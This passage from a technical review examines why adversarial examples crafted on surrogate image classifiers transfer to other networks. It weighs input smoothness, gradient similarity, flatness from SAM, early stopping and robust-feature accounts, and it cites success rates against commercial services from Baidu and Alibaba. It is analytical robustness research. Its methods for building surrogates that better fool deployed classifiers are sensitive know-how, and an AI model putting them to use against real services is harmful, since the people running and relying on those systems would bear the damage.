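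The timing also puts SWA at a disadvantage on CIFAR-10. The best single checkpoint comes from epoch 54, while SWA averages weights from roughly epochs 113 to 150, when transfer is already declining. Averaging the weights from the first few epochs after a learning-rate cut might combine the benefits of early stopping and SWA, but Gubri and colleagues did not test this.

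## The view that input smoothness and gradient agreement decide transfer

The surrogate's weights affect an attack only through the gradients they produce on images. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang and colleagues therefore explain good transfer by two properties in input space. They argue that a surrogate works well if its loss gradient changes slowly as the image changes and points in roughly the same direction as the target's. Training methods that improve one of these properties often worsen the other, so choosing a surrogate usually means compromising between them.

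### The two properties

Let F be the surrogate and G the target, and write L_F(x) and L_G(x) for their losses on an image x with its true label.

- Input smoothness depends on the curvature κ_F(x), the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives ∇²ₓL_F(x). A surrogate is smooth if κ_F(x) is small on average over real images.
- Gradient similarity is the cosine between the two networks' gradients at the same image: S(x) = ∇ₓL_F(x) · ∇ₓL_G(x) / ( ‖∇ₓL_F(x)‖₂ · ‖∇ₓL_G(x)‖₂ )

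An attacker can measure smoothness on the surrogate alone, as Benz and colleagues did with LIGS. Gradient similarity also depends on the target, so an attacker can't measure it without access to the target.

Gradient similarity indicates whether the attack's initial direction is useful against the target, and smoothness indicates how far the attack can move before that direction stops being useful. Smoothness alone is no advantage, because it preserves disagreement between the gradients as well as agreement as the image is altered. *TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the theory behind this view, uses smoothness for defense. It trains the members of an ensemble to be smooth and to have gradients at right angles to each other, so that an attack on one member does not fool the rest. Right angles alone would not be enough, because the gradients of two rough networks could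 still line up a short distance from the original image.

### A lower bound on transfer

Zhang and colleagues adapt a theorem from *TRS* that gives a minimum probability of transfer. For a perturbation δ whose overall length (L2 norm) is at most ε, the full bound from their proof is

Pr(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (γ_F + γ_G) − [ε(1 + α) − c_F(1 − α)] / (ε − c_G) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − c_G)] · √(2 − 2S_min)

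Transfer here means that both networks classify the original image correctly and the altered one wrongly. The terms are as follows.

- 1 − α is the probability that the perturbation fools the surrogate.
- γ_F and γ_G are the two networks' error rates on unaltered images.
- c_F is the distance that a perturbation must have moved along the surrogate's gradient if it fooled the surrogate.
- c_G is a distance along the target's gradient that is enough to fool the target on any image.
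- S_min is the lowest gradient similarity on any image.

Curvature enters through the two distances. Write M_F(x) for the lowest loss that any wrong label gives the surrogate on the altered image, and κ̄_F for the surrogate's highest curvature on any real image. Then

c_F = min over x of [ M_F(x) − L_F(x) − κ̄_F · ε²/2 ] / ‖∇ₓL_F(x)‖₂

The target's constant, c_G, has the same formula as c_F, except that it takes the maximum over images and adds the curvature term instead of subtracting it. If the surrogate's loss is highly curved, curvature may account for much of the change in loss that fooled the surrogate, so a successful attack need not have moved far along the gradient. A smoother surrogate therefore has a larger c_F and a higher bound.

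The proof then converts movement along one gradient into movement along the other. If u_F and u_G are the two gradients scaled to length one, the distance between them is √(2 − 2S), and so

δ · u_G ≥ δ · u_F − ε · √(2 − 2S)

If the right-hand side is large enough to reach c_G, the target must misclassify the image too.

*TRS* measured smoothness by the fastest change in the gradient anywhere in input space. Zhang and colleagues replace this with the curvature at real images, which they can estimate. This leaves a gap in the proof, which requires a limit on the curvature at every point between the original image and the altered one.

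### The bound at realistic similarities

Even without this gap, the bound gives no guarantee for real networks. In the most favorable case, the attack always fools the surrogate and neither network makes errors on clean images. A perturbation of length ε can't move farther than ε along any gradient, so c_F is at most ε. With c_F at this maximum and c_G at zero (Zhang and colleagues expect it to be small), the bound reduces to 1 − √(2 − 2S_min):

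| Gradient similarity | Guaranteed probability of transfer, at best |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | −0.31 |
| 0.25 | −0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 |

A probability is never below zero, so the bound is uninformative unless the similarity exceeds 0.5. Measured similarities are much lower. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found a median of about 0.25 between CIFAR-10 networks trained at ordinary learning rates. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 0.141 between a ResNet-18 and a VGG16, and their best surrogate reached 0.219. The bound also uses the lowest similarity on any image, which is even lower.

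Attacks transfer anyway because they point roughly along the surrogate's gradient, while the proof covers the worst case, in which the perturbation points directly against the difference between the two gradients. At a similarity of 0.25, an attack exactly along the surrogate's gradient moves 0.25ε along the target's gradient, while the inequality guarantees only −0.22ε. A cosine of 0.25 is large for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, because two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

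The theorem is therefore useful as a list of what might matter, and the case for the view rests on experiments.

### Adversarial training smooths the surrogate but turns its gradients away

Zhang and colleagues started from Springer and colleagues' finding that slight adversarial training improves a surrogate and strong adversarial training does not. They adversarially trained surrogates with L2 perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette.

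Adversarial training smooths a network because its loss is the ordinary loss plus the rise that the worst perturbation causes:

max L(x + δ) = L(x) + [ max L(x + δ) − L(x) ]

If the image is close to a local minimum of the loss, the part in brackets is about ½κε². Training with twice the budget therefore penalizes the same curvature four times as heavily. In the experiments, curvature fell steeply at small budgets and then leveled off, since there was little left to remove. The similarity between the surrogate's gradients and those of ordinary targets fell gradually over the whole range of budgets. Transfer rose while the gain in smoothness was large, then declined as the surrogate's gradients kept drifting away from the targets'.

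The same pattern appeared in attacks on commercial image-recognition services, whose training methods and data the researchers did not control. With ImageNette images and a budget of 8/255 per pixel, examples from an ordinary surrogate fooled Baidu's service 30.0% of the time, compared with 38.2% for a surrogate adversarially trained with a budget of 1 and 22.2% for one trained with a budget of 5. For Alibaba's service, the three rates were 18.6%, 35.0% and 15.6%.

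Smoothness and similarity changed together in these experiments, so something else that adversarial training alters could also have caused the rise and fall. For example, the idea of very non-robust features predicts the same curve.

### Data augmentation

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the surrogate's gradients become less similar to the target's because adversarial training changes the data. Real images fill only a small part of input space, and many adversarial examples lie outside that part. A surrogate trained on such examples therefore learns from a different distribution than the target. If this explanation is right, other changes to the training data should also reduce gradient similarity.

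They tested four common augmentations, each at five strengths. Mixup and CutMix combine pairs of images and their labels, cutout hides a random part of the image, and label smoothing trains the network to give some probability to the wrong classes. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 attacks that use ResNet-18 surrogates against a ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Augmentation | Success, weakest setting | Success, strongest setting | Surrogate accuracy, strongest setting |
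|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 54.3% | 94.4% |
| Cutout | 51.5% | 37.7% | 95.8% |
| Mixup | 34.7% | 18.5% | 96.1% |
| Label smoothing | 33.4% | 32.8% | 94.4% |
| CutMix | 29.3% | 13.5% | 95.9% |

Every augmentation lowered the success rate, although mild cutout made almost no difference on ImageNette. The three that change the labels also reduced gradient similarity most. For a VGG16 target, the average similarity fell from 0.141 to 0.103 with cutout, and to between 0.035 and 0.047 with the other three.

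These results are also evidence against using overfitting as a general guide to choosing surrogates. Within Li and colleagues' training runs, checkpoints with a small gap between training and test accuracy transferred better, but training with strong mixup or CutMix gives smaller gaps than ordinary training and much worse transfer.

The evidence that a change of distribution causes the drift is mixed. If this were the cause, two networks trained with the same augmentation should have gradients about as similar as those of two ordinary networks. This holds for a ResNet-18 and a VGG16 trained with mixup, which have a similarity of 0.160, or with cutout, which have 0.140. But the similarity is only 0.064 for two networks trained with CutMix and 0.022 for two trained with label smoothing. CutMix and label smoothing seem to make gradients more specific to each network instead of turning them all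 in a new common direction.

With mixup, better gradient agreement can also come with worse transfer. An ordinary surrogate has a gradient similarity of only 0.038 to a VGG16 trained with mixup, a quarter of the mixup surrogate's. Yet it fools that target 69.3% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the mixup surrogate. Gradient agreement on clean images can't explain this alone. Zhang and colleagues found that mixup mostly makes CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, which would fit the idea that both smoothness and gradient agreement matter.

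Label smoothing lowered the measured curvature on both datasets, but transfer was always worse than with ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the drop in gradient similarity outweighed the gain in smoothness. However, part of that gain may not be real, because curvature depends on the scale of the loss. Dividing a network's loss by ten would make its curvature ten times smaller, but a sign-gradient attack would produce the same adversarial examples. Label smoothing is known to shrink gradients, so it could lower the curvature without making the gradient's direction steadier. A measure of direction alone, such as LIGS, would avoid this problem.

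### Penalizing the surrogate's gradients

An attacker can make a surrogate smoother without changing its data by adding a penalty to the training loss. Penalizing the second derivatives directly would take too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues penalize first derivatives as a substitute:

- Input gradient regularization (IR) adds λ · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂, the size of the loss gradient.
- Input Jacobian regularization (JR) adds λ · ‖∇ₓz(x)‖_F, where z(x) is the list of scores that the network gives the classes before it converts them to probabilities. The norm takes the square root of the sum of all the squared derivatives.

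The two are related but not equivalent. If pᵢ is the probability given to class i and y is the true class, the usual classification loss has the gradient

∇ₓL = Σᵢ pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓz_y

If every score is insensitive to the image, the loss gradient vanishes, so a strong Jacobian penalty also shrinks the loss gradient. But a small loss gradient doesn't imply a small Jacobian. When the probability of the right class, p_y, is close to one, the terms in the loss gradient nearly cancel, however sensitive the scores are. The Jacobian penalty still applies to such images, while the loss-gradient penalty nearly disappears.

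For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also trained surrogates with SAM and with explicit gradient regularization (ER), which penalizes the gradient with respect to the weights. They kept the penalties small enough for every surrogate to stay above 90% accuracy. The table gives two CIFAR-10 success rates at a budget of 4/255, and its last column is an average over four targets at 8/255.

| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 target | CIFAR-10, VGG16 target | Gradient similarity to VGG16 | ImageNette average |
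|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.3% | 42.3% | 0.141 | 27.1% |
| Adversarial training | 59.0% | 50.3% | 0.139 | 58.1% |
| IR | 62.3% | 55.6% | 0.139 | 67.9% |
| ER | 64.9% | 52.5% | 0.153 | 31.4% |
| JR | 74.2% | 65.8% | 0.185 | 69.8% |
| SAM | 76.1% | 64.3% | 0.196 | 52.1% |
| SAM with IR | 64.7% | 58.2% | 0.153 | 78.1% |
| SAM with JR | 83.1% | 70.1% | 0.219 | 77.3% |

Comparing standard training with IR comes close to isolating the effect of smoothness. The two surrogates' gradients agree with the VGG16's almost equally well, but the IR surrogate is much smoother and its success rate is 13 points higher. Gradient agreement matters too, since the SAM surrogate is less smooth than the IR one but does better against both CIFAR-10 targets in the table.

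On ImageNette the order reverses, and both input penalties beat SAM. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that neither property is enough by itself, so they combine SAM with an input penalty. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, SAM with JR was the best surrogate against all four targets, while SAM with IR was worse than SAM alone. On ImageNette at 8/255, SAM with IR was slightly ahead of SAM with JR. The right penalty to add therefore depends on the dataset and the budget.

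### Why SAM's gradients agree with the target's

The input penalties smooth more than SAM, as expected, because they act directly on the gradients with respect to the image, while SAM affects those gradients only through the weights. SAM's high gradient similarity is harder to explain. In comparisons between networks of the same architecture, SAM was the only method whose surrogate agreed better than the standard one with networks from every training method tested.

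Zhang and colleagues suggest that a SAM network acts like an average of many networks. They cite Möllenhoff and Khan, who derived SAM as an approximation to a Bayesian objective, which averages over plausible weights. An average would keep what the networks have in common and cancel many of their individual quirks.

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that each ordinary network's gradient consists of a part common to all networks and a part of its own that is unrelated to the others. If two such networks have a similarity of s, the average gradient of K networks has the following similarity to a new one:

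s / √( s + (1 − s)/K )

Starting from s = 0.141, averaging two ordinary networks gives 0.187 and averaging three gives 0.216. SAM alone gives 0.196, and SAM with JR gives 0.219. If the averaging explanation is right, one SAM network gives roughly the benefit of averaging two or three ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues call their explanation speculative and did not test it by comparing SAM's gradients with an actual average.

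### How well the two properties predict success

Across their surrogates, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely each property tracked the success rate. The correlations for the ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10 were:

| Perturbation budget | Smoothness | Gradient similarity | Variance explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 91% |
| 8/255 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 89% |
| 16/255 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 88% |

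Smoothness matters more as the budget grows, which is expected if it determines how far the initial direction stays useful. The regularizers show the same shift. Against the ResNet-50, JR beats IR by 12 points at 4/255, but IR is slightly ahead at 8/255 and 16/255, even though its gradients agree less with those of the VGG16. For the other CIFAR-10 targets and for ImageNette, smoothness and gradient agreement together explain 69% to 92% of the variance. Adding the surrogate's accuracy and how often the attack fools the surrogate improves the prediction only slightly.

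Good prediction is weaker evidence of a cause than these figures suggest. For a small step of length t along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by

t · S(x) · ‖∇ₓL_G(x)‖₂

Gradient similarity is therefore almost a direct measurement of how well a very small attack transfers, so it correlates strongly with success at 4/255 nearly by definition. This correlation does not explain why some surrogates have gradients closer to the target's. Shared features or flatter weights could be the reason, so this view can be right about the immediate mechanism while one of the others is right about its source.

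Zimmer and Karame kept the attacker's surrogates fixed, trained the target at different learning rates, and attacked it at 8/255 with a method that uses ten surrogates. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 classified essentially none of the altered images correctly when trained at a learning rate of 0.1, 31% at 0.001, and 48% at 0.0001. As the learning rate fell, the target became less smooth and its gradient similarity to a surrogate approached zero.

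The lower learning rates also cut clean accuracy from 95% to 89% and 83%, so the targets differed in more than their gradients. Zimmer and Karame argue that a less smooth target lowers their theoretical upper limit on transfer. In their formula, however, more curvature in the target raises the limit if nothing else changes. Only the drop in gradient agreement lowers it, so the theory supports only that part of their explanation.

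### The same explanation for early stopping

Miller and Vosoughi had already explained early stopping in much the same way in 2020. They suggested that an undertrained surrogate keeps gradients common to many architectures and has a simpler loss, with fewer local peaks to trap the attack. They measured both properties throughout training on CIFAR-10.

They measured gradient similarity as the cosine between surrogate and target gradients, averaged over the clean test images. It rose sharply after epoch 30, when the learning rate dropped and transfer improved. Higher similarity correlated with lower target accuracy under attack for all 25 pairs of architectures, with coefficients between −0.53 and −0.99. But in many cases similarity hardly declined after transfer had peaked. Gradient similarity on clean images can therefore help explain why transfer improves, but not why it later gets worse.

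Miller and Vosoughi attribute the later decline to curvature, which they estimated from how much the input gradient changed over a small step away from the image. In every architecture except MobileNetV2, curvature reached a local minimum at the epoch with the best transfer and was much higher at the end of training. MobileNetV2 had the strongest correlations between similarity and transfer, from −0.95 to −0.99, as one would expect without a dip in curvature to affect the results.

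They then checked whether their curvature measure reflected local peaks. Momentum is supposed to help an attack escape such peaks, so it should help more when curvature is high. Across epochs, the correlation between curvature and the advantage of momentum averaged 0.86. ResNet18 had the lowest curvature of the five at every epoch, which could explain why it was the best surrogate and why momentum hardly helped at its best checkpoint.

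Miller and Vosoughi fitted a regression that predicts the target's accuracy from similarity, its square, curvature, and a constant for each surrogate architecture. It explained 68% of the variance, and similarity and curvature were both significant (p < 0.001), although neighboring epochs of one run are not independent.

The timing also fits the flatness view, because the weight-space curvature that Gubri and colleagues measured fell at the learning-rate cuts and then rose. Miller and Vosoughi described the decline in similar terms, as the network overfitting to "the local loss landscape" after the learning rate drops. When they used a cyclical learning rate, transfer rose and fell with the cycle. A surrogate can therefore recover from the decline if the learning rate goes up again, so an explanation based on input smoothness must allow for gradients becoming smooth again late in training.

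## Do surrogates lose robust features as training continues?

In 2023, Gubri and colleagues tested a prediction of the feature-based view. If a surrogate begins with mostly robust features and ends with mostly non-robust ones, its attacks should get worse at fooling networks that use robust features and better at fooling networks that use non-robust ones. Instead, transfer to both kinds of network peaked at the same epoch and then fell. This is good evidence that training doesn't simply replace robust features with non-robust ones, but it doesn't rule out other versions of the view.

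### Why the curves should cross

If a surrogate learns robust features first, an attack on an early checkpoint mostly changes robust features, so it should fool a target that uses only robust features more often than one that uses only non-robust features. An attack on the last checkpoint mostly changes non-robust features, so the reverse should hold. From the best early checkpoint onward, transfer to the first target should therefore fall while transfer to the second rises, so that the two curves form an X.

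Gubri and colleagues expected the same X-shaped pattern with the roles reversed, when surrogates trained on one kind of feature attack ordinary targets. They expected transfer to keep improving for a surrogate trained on non-robust features, as it learns more of them, and to fall steadily for one trained on robust features. The second prediction is less clear. On the feature-based view, transfer declines because surrogates learn brittle features late in training, and a surrogate trained on robust features has almost none to learn, so its transfer arguably shouldn't fall at all.

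### Surrogates trained on one kind of feature

For the reversed test, Gubri and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on D_R and another on D_NR, the altered versions of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and colleagues had released. At every epoch, they used each network to make adversarial examples from ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and tested them on their ten ordinary targets. They repeated the training three times. For all ten targets, transfer from both surrogates peaked around epochs 50 and 100, when the learning rate drops, and declined after each peak.

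The D_NR result is weak evidence because, as Benz and colleagues point out, D_NR also contains robust features. The procedure for making D_NR doesn't limit how far a starting image may change. Their version takes 1,000 steps of length 0.1, so an image can move a distance of up to 100, while no two CIFAR-10 images are more than about 55 apart (the square root of 3,072). The procedure could in principle redraw the whole picture, including large patterns such as ears. A surrogate trained on D_NR is therefore much like an ordinary one, so it's no surprise that its transfer follows a similar curve.

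The D_R result is harder to explain with the feature-based view, because transfer fell even though the training set contained few non-robust features. The network may instead have memorized accidental details of its training images. Such details can be brittle, but they don't predict the labels of new images, so they don't meet Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features.

This result may also count against explanations based on input smoothness. The ResNet-18 that Benz and colleagues trained on D_R had very steady input gradients (a LIGS above 0.9). If the ResNet-50 behaved the same way, its transfer declined without much loss of smoothness. Nobody has measured both in one network, and the two teams used different architectures and learning rates.

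D_rand and D_det would have made a better test than D_NR, but Gubri and colleagues left them out because training on them was unstable. Even on D_NR, they had to halve the initial learning rate to 0.05. The instability looks solvable, because Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on both sets for just as long, with learning-rate cuts at the same epochs. They used an initial learning rate of 0.01 for D_rand, and 0.1 without data augmentation for D_det.

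### Targets trained on one kind of feature

The second experiment did use D_rand and D_det. Gubri and colleagues trained the surrogate on ordinary CIFAR-10 and attacked four ResNet-50 targets, each trained on a different altered set:

| Target's training set | Features that help the target on normal images | Perturbation budget |
|---|---|---|
| D_R | Mostly robust | 16/255 |
| D_NR | Both kinds | 2/255 |
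| D_rand | Almost only non-robust | 1/255 |
| D_det | Non-robust | 1/255 |

The same epoch of surrogate training was best against all four targets, and transfer to each of them declined afterward. The target trained on D_rand gives the clearest evidence against the idea that an ordinary surrogate simply exchanges robust features for non-robust ones that other networks share. This target relies little on robust features, so such an exchange should have made the surrogate better at fooling it. The target trained on D_det gives weaker evidence, because a network can also learn the D_det labels from robust features.

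The budgets differ because the D_R target is harder to fool than the others. A change of 1/255 would rarely fool it, and a change of 16/255 would probably fool the others almost every time. Each curve uses a single budget, so the timing of its peak is still valid. However, the sizes of the declines are not comparable across curves, and Gubri and colleagues warn against comparing the curves' heights. Transfer to the robust target may therefore have fallen much further than transfer to the non-robust ones, as it would if the surrogate were losing robust features.

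### Transfer as a stand-in for similarity

Gubri and colleagues treat transfer as a measure of how similar two networks' internal representations are, and conclude that an early checkpoint resembles both robust-feature and non-robust-feature networks more closely than the final checkpoint does. But transfer also depends on how well the attack works. If the surrogate's loss becomes rougher around each image, attacks could transfer worse to every target even if its features stay the same.

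A general decline like this could hide a real shift between the two kinds of feature. Suppose that the success rate is the share of the perturbation that affects features the target uses, multiplied by a factor for the general quality of the attack. The numbers below are invented:

| Checkpoint | Robust share | Non-robust share | Attack quality | Success on robust target | Success on non-robust target |
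|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40% | 40% |
| Late | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20% | 30% |

Both success rates fall, even though the surrogate has moved toward non-robust features. The shift is visible only in the relative declines, since one rate falls by half and the other by a quarter. The real experiment uses different budgets, so its declines cannot be compared this way.

Gubri and colleagues write in their introduction that they "invalidate" the hypothesis, but in the abstract, last revised in February 2024, they write only that they "tend to refute" it. The milder wording fits the evidence better, because the experiments count against late-learned non-robust features as the whole explanation but do not directly measure which features the surrogate has at each epoch.

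### Whether networks learn robust features first

The evidence is mixed on whether networks learn robust features before non-robust ones. Besides the test with conflicting features by Benz and colleagues, *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (Wang and Horne, 2020) gives some support for this order. It found a stage of training at which networks start to rely heavily on non-robust features to raise their accuracy on normal images.

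More generally, networks learn simple predictive features before complex ones, as Theodosis explains in the lecture notes *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*. When simple features carry no information about the label, gradient descent has trouble getting started. This could be why the network that Benz and colleagues trained on D_rand was so slow to start learning.

Simple features aren't always robust. For example, a sum of faint pixel differences is linear but brittle. Whether the simplest features are robust depends on the dataset.

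Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, describe a case in which non-robust features win from the start. They divide each artificial image into patches. A few patches contain a strong robust feature of strength α, and many contain a weak non-robust feature of strength β. They then analyze how a two-layer network learns to classify these images. Let A and B be the weights that the network gives to the robust and the non-robust feature. Early in training, each step increases them roughly in proportion to

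A² · Σα³ for the robust feature, summed over its patches
B² · Σβ³ for the non-robust feature, summed over its patches

In their simulation, each image has one robust patch with α = 2 and 15 non-robust patches with β = 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so the non-robust feature grows faster. Growth also speeds up as the weight increases, which widens the gap. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, its gradients shrink, and the robust feature is unlikely to catch up.

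The result depends on the strengths that Li and Li chose. With α = 3, the robust sum would be 27, and the robust feature should win. The same is true of the conflicting-features test, where Benz and colleagues set the strength of the non-robust patterns by choosing the size of the perturbations.

Li and Li also tested real images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They made robust and non-robust versions of the images, much as Ilyas and colleagues had, and tracked the network's accuracy on each version during training, which they call feature learning accuracy. Under standard training, the networks learned mainly non-robust features on all three datasets. The non-robust versions probably contain some robust features too, for the same reason that D_NR does. But a network that relied only on robust features should do about equally well on both versions, so a gap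 between them still suggests that the network uses non-robust features.

The most recent evidence suggests that late training makes networks more brittle without necessarily removing robust features. Yang and colleagues made networks more robust to image corruption by freezing the first layers early. When they varied the freezing point for a ResNet-18 from epoch 0 to epoch 40, freezing helped at every point they tried, and slightly more the earlier it happened.

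First layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random starting weights, so they have learned no robust features that freezing could preserve. The benefit must come from what they don't learn later. Networks with protected first layers also made fewer errors when Yang and colleagues disturbed the medium and fine detail of images, where many researchers think non-robust features lie. Yang and colleagues did not test transfer attacks, but their results fit better with the idea that late training adds brittle patterns than with the idea that the network first learns robust features and then loses them.

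### How both sets of findings could hold

Even if networks learn robust features first, that may not be why transfer declines. Under a constant learning rate, transfer leveled off instead of falling, so something else that happens after the learning rate is cut may cause the decline.

The features learned late in training may instead be what Chaoning Zhang and colleagues call "very non-robust features", which are too specific to one network to help against any target. This would explain why transfer to all four targets fell together in the second experiment. The decline on D_R is still evidence against this idea, unless D_R contains such features or the network memorized something equally brittle.

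Robust features could also become more specific to one network. Yang and colleagues mention the known problem of robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness to attack peaks early in training and then declines. Something similar might explain the D_R result. But Miller and Vosoughi's experiments limit this explanation, because they found no benefit from early stopping when adversarial training had made both the surrogate and the target robust.

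Robust and non-robust features may be too entangled for either experiment to work as intended. If they are as entangled as *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* proposes, an attack on robust features also disturbs non-robust ones. An early checkpoint that relied entirely on robust features could then be the best surrogate even against a target trained on D_rand, and the matching peaks would be compatible with the original order of learning.

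### An experiment that could settle it

A natural first step would be to run the missing half of the first experiment by training surrogates on D_rand and D_det with the settings that worked for Benz and colleagues. Researchers could also attack all the targets at several shared budgets. Recording feature learning accuracy at each checkpoint would show which features the surrogate uses, so researchers would not have to infer them from transfer.

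Artificial data would allow a more exact test, because researchers would know every feature in advance. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes a dataset of this kind, built to study how networks represent features. Robust features have a strength of 6.0 and non-robust ones a strength of 0.2, and there are more non-robust features than robust ones. If each feature corresponds to a direction of length one in input space, at right angles to the others, then the share of a perturbation δ that falls on the robust features is

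Σ (δ · u)² / ‖δ‖₂², summed over the robust feature directions u

The same formula gives the non-robust share. Whatever remains lies outside every real feature and reflects noise or memorized details. Researchers could measure these shares at each checkpoint and train several targets to find out which features they have in common. The competing explanations predict different results as transfer declines:

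| Explanation | What should happen to the perturbation late in training |
|---|---|
| The surrogate swaps robust features for non-robust ones | The robust share falls, the non-robust share rises, and targets that use non-robust features become easier to fool |
| The surrogate learns brittle features that few networks share | The non-robust share rises, but mostly on features the targets don't use |
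| The surrogate memorizes its training images | Both shares fall and the remainder grows |
| The loss becomes rougher around each image | The shares hold steady at the first attack step and change at later ones |

Researchers could then remove the non-robust part of a late perturbation, scale the rest up to the original budget, and test it on the targets again. If late-learned non-robust features are the reason the attack weakens, this should restore most of the lost transfer.

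The experiment would have to cover a range of feature strengths. Under Li and Li's growth rule, one robust feature of strength 6.0 grows as fast as 27,000 non-robust features of strength 0.2 combined, so a network trained on that dataset would almost certainly learn the robust features first. To draw conclusions about photographs, researchers would also need to estimate how strong robust and non-robust features are in them.

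## Is flatness the cause of better transfer?

SAM trains a network to reach weights around which the loss is flat, and attacks made on SAM-trained surrogates transfer much better than attacks made on ordinary ones. Flatness is the obvious explanation, but SAM also changes a network in other ways, and two networks that behave identically can differ in flatness by the usual measures. Control experiments make the simplest alternative explanations unlikely. The weakest part of the case for flatness is the claim that a flat loss around the weights produces wide loss peaks around images.

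### Accuracy and weight decay

On ImageNet, l-SAM improves transfer even though it gives lower accuracy than SGD. This is evidence against the explanation that flat networks transfer better only because they have learned the task better.

Another possibility is that any strong regularization would improve transfer, by making the surrogate simpler or less dependent on its particular training images. Gubri and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 surrogates on CIFAR-10 with seven strengths of weight decay, from 0.000005 to 0.005. The two larger networks transferred best at 0.0005, the value also used to train the targets, and stronger weight decay made transfer worse. The ResNet-18 transferred best at a value below 0.0005. Gubri and colleagues suggest that a small network needs more freedom to imitate larger ones.

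For the larger networks, matching the target's weight decay worked better than regularizing more strongly. The Bayesian view predicts this, because weight decay sets the prior, and a surrogate with the target's prior has the same posterior over weights. l-SAM is an exception, because it improves transfer even though it makes the surrogate's training less like that of the targets, which Gubri and colleagues trained with SGD.

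The control experiment covers only one dataset, with one surrogate for each setting, and it does not hold flatness constant. Weight decay can even raise the measured sharpness of a network with batch normalization, because it shrinks weights whose scale doesn't affect the output. The experiment rules out regularization in general as the explanation, but it doesn't show that flatness is the cause.

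### A second penalty on sharp weights

If flatness is enough, other methods that encourage it should also improve transfer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried one of them, explicit gradient regularization (ER), which adds this penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) · ‖∇_w L(w)‖₂²

For a small neighborhood, the worst-case loss that SAM minimizes is about L(w) + ρ · ‖∇_w L(w)‖₂. Both methods therefore penalize the length of the same gradient, but their surrogates gave quite different results on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. The ± figures give the spread over three training runs.

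| Target | Standard training | ER | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.3% ± 2.9 | 64.9% ± 3.3 | 76.1% ± 1.5 |
| VGG16 | 42.3% ± 1.9 | 52.5% ± 1.9 | 64.3% ± 2.1 |
| Inception v3 | 53.6% ± 2.3 | 54.2% ± 6.7 | 74.5% ± 0.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.7% ± 2.0 | 62.8% ± 10.9 | 88.5% ± 0.4 |

ER helps against two of the targets, makes almost no difference against Inception v3, and on average does worse than standard training against DenseNet-121. SAM helps against all four, with much less variation between runs. Either SAM does something useful besides flattening the loss in weight space, or ER flattens it less. Comparing the sharpness of the ER and SAM surrogates would help decide which.

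### High learning rates and learning-rate cuts

*LGV* reports that SGD reaches flatter weights when the learning rate increases. This seems to contradict *Going Further*, which reports that sharpness drops when the learning rate decreases.

The two results are compatible because the papers compare different networks. *LGV* compares its weights with those of a fully trained network, which has settled into a narrow minimum after many epochs at low learning rates. *Going Further* compares the weights just before a learning-rate cut with those just after it, when SGD has only begun to descend.

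The picture of SGD descending into a valley fits both findings. A high learning rate takes SGD out of the narrow hole but keeps it bouncing between the walls of a wide valley. Lowering the learning rate then lets it move toward the flatter middle.

Averaging the LGV weights has much the same effect as cutting the learning rate, because the bouncing largely cancels out in the mean. The bouncing may also explain why a single LGV network is a poor surrogate even though it is flatter than the fully trained one. It resembles a checkpoint from just before a learning-rate cut, when SGD has reached a wide valley but has not yet moved to the middle.

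This account combines epoch-by-epoch measurements from CIFAR-10 with LGV measurements from ImageNet. Researchers could test it by raising and then cutting the learning rate of a single fully trained network while tracking its sharpness and transfer.

### Rescaling the weights

Sharpness can change a great deal while the network's behavior stays exactly the same. Take a tiny network with two positive weights, f(x) = a · max(0, b · x), and train it to output 1 when x = 1. With squared error, the loss is

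L = ½(ab − 1)²

Every pair of weights with ab = 1 fits perfectly and computes the same function. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at these points is a² + b², which is 2 for a = b = 1 and 100.01 for a = 10 and b = 0.1. The second network is 50 times as sharp by this measure, but both networks have the same outputs and input gradients, so an attacker would get the same adversarial examples from either.

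Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. It means Hessian sharpness can't by itself determine transfer. Whether it undermines the experiments depends on how much their training methods change the scale of the weights.

Batch normalization makes such changes easy. Multiplying the weights before a normalization layer by c leaves the network's output unchanged but divides their Hessian by c². The largest eigenvalue falls from 558 for the ordinary ResNet-50 to 168 for an LGV network, and weights 1.8 times as long could account for the entire drop. A high learning rate tends to lengthen these weights, so rescaling may explain part of LGV's apparent flatness. It can't explain why the mean of the LGV weights is flatter still, because the mean of several vectors is never longer than their average length.

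SAM's neighborhood has the same weakness, since a fixed distance ρ is a larger relative change for short weights than for long ones. ASAM avoids this by limiting how far each weight moves in proportion to its size. In the small example, changing a and b by the fractions s and t gives a loss of

½((1 + s)(1 + t) − 1)²

for every pair with ab = 1, so all the equivalent networks are equally sharp. l-AGSAM, which uses this relative neighborhood, transfers at least as well as l-SAM on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The benefit of training for flatness therefore doesn't depend on a definition that rescaling can distort.

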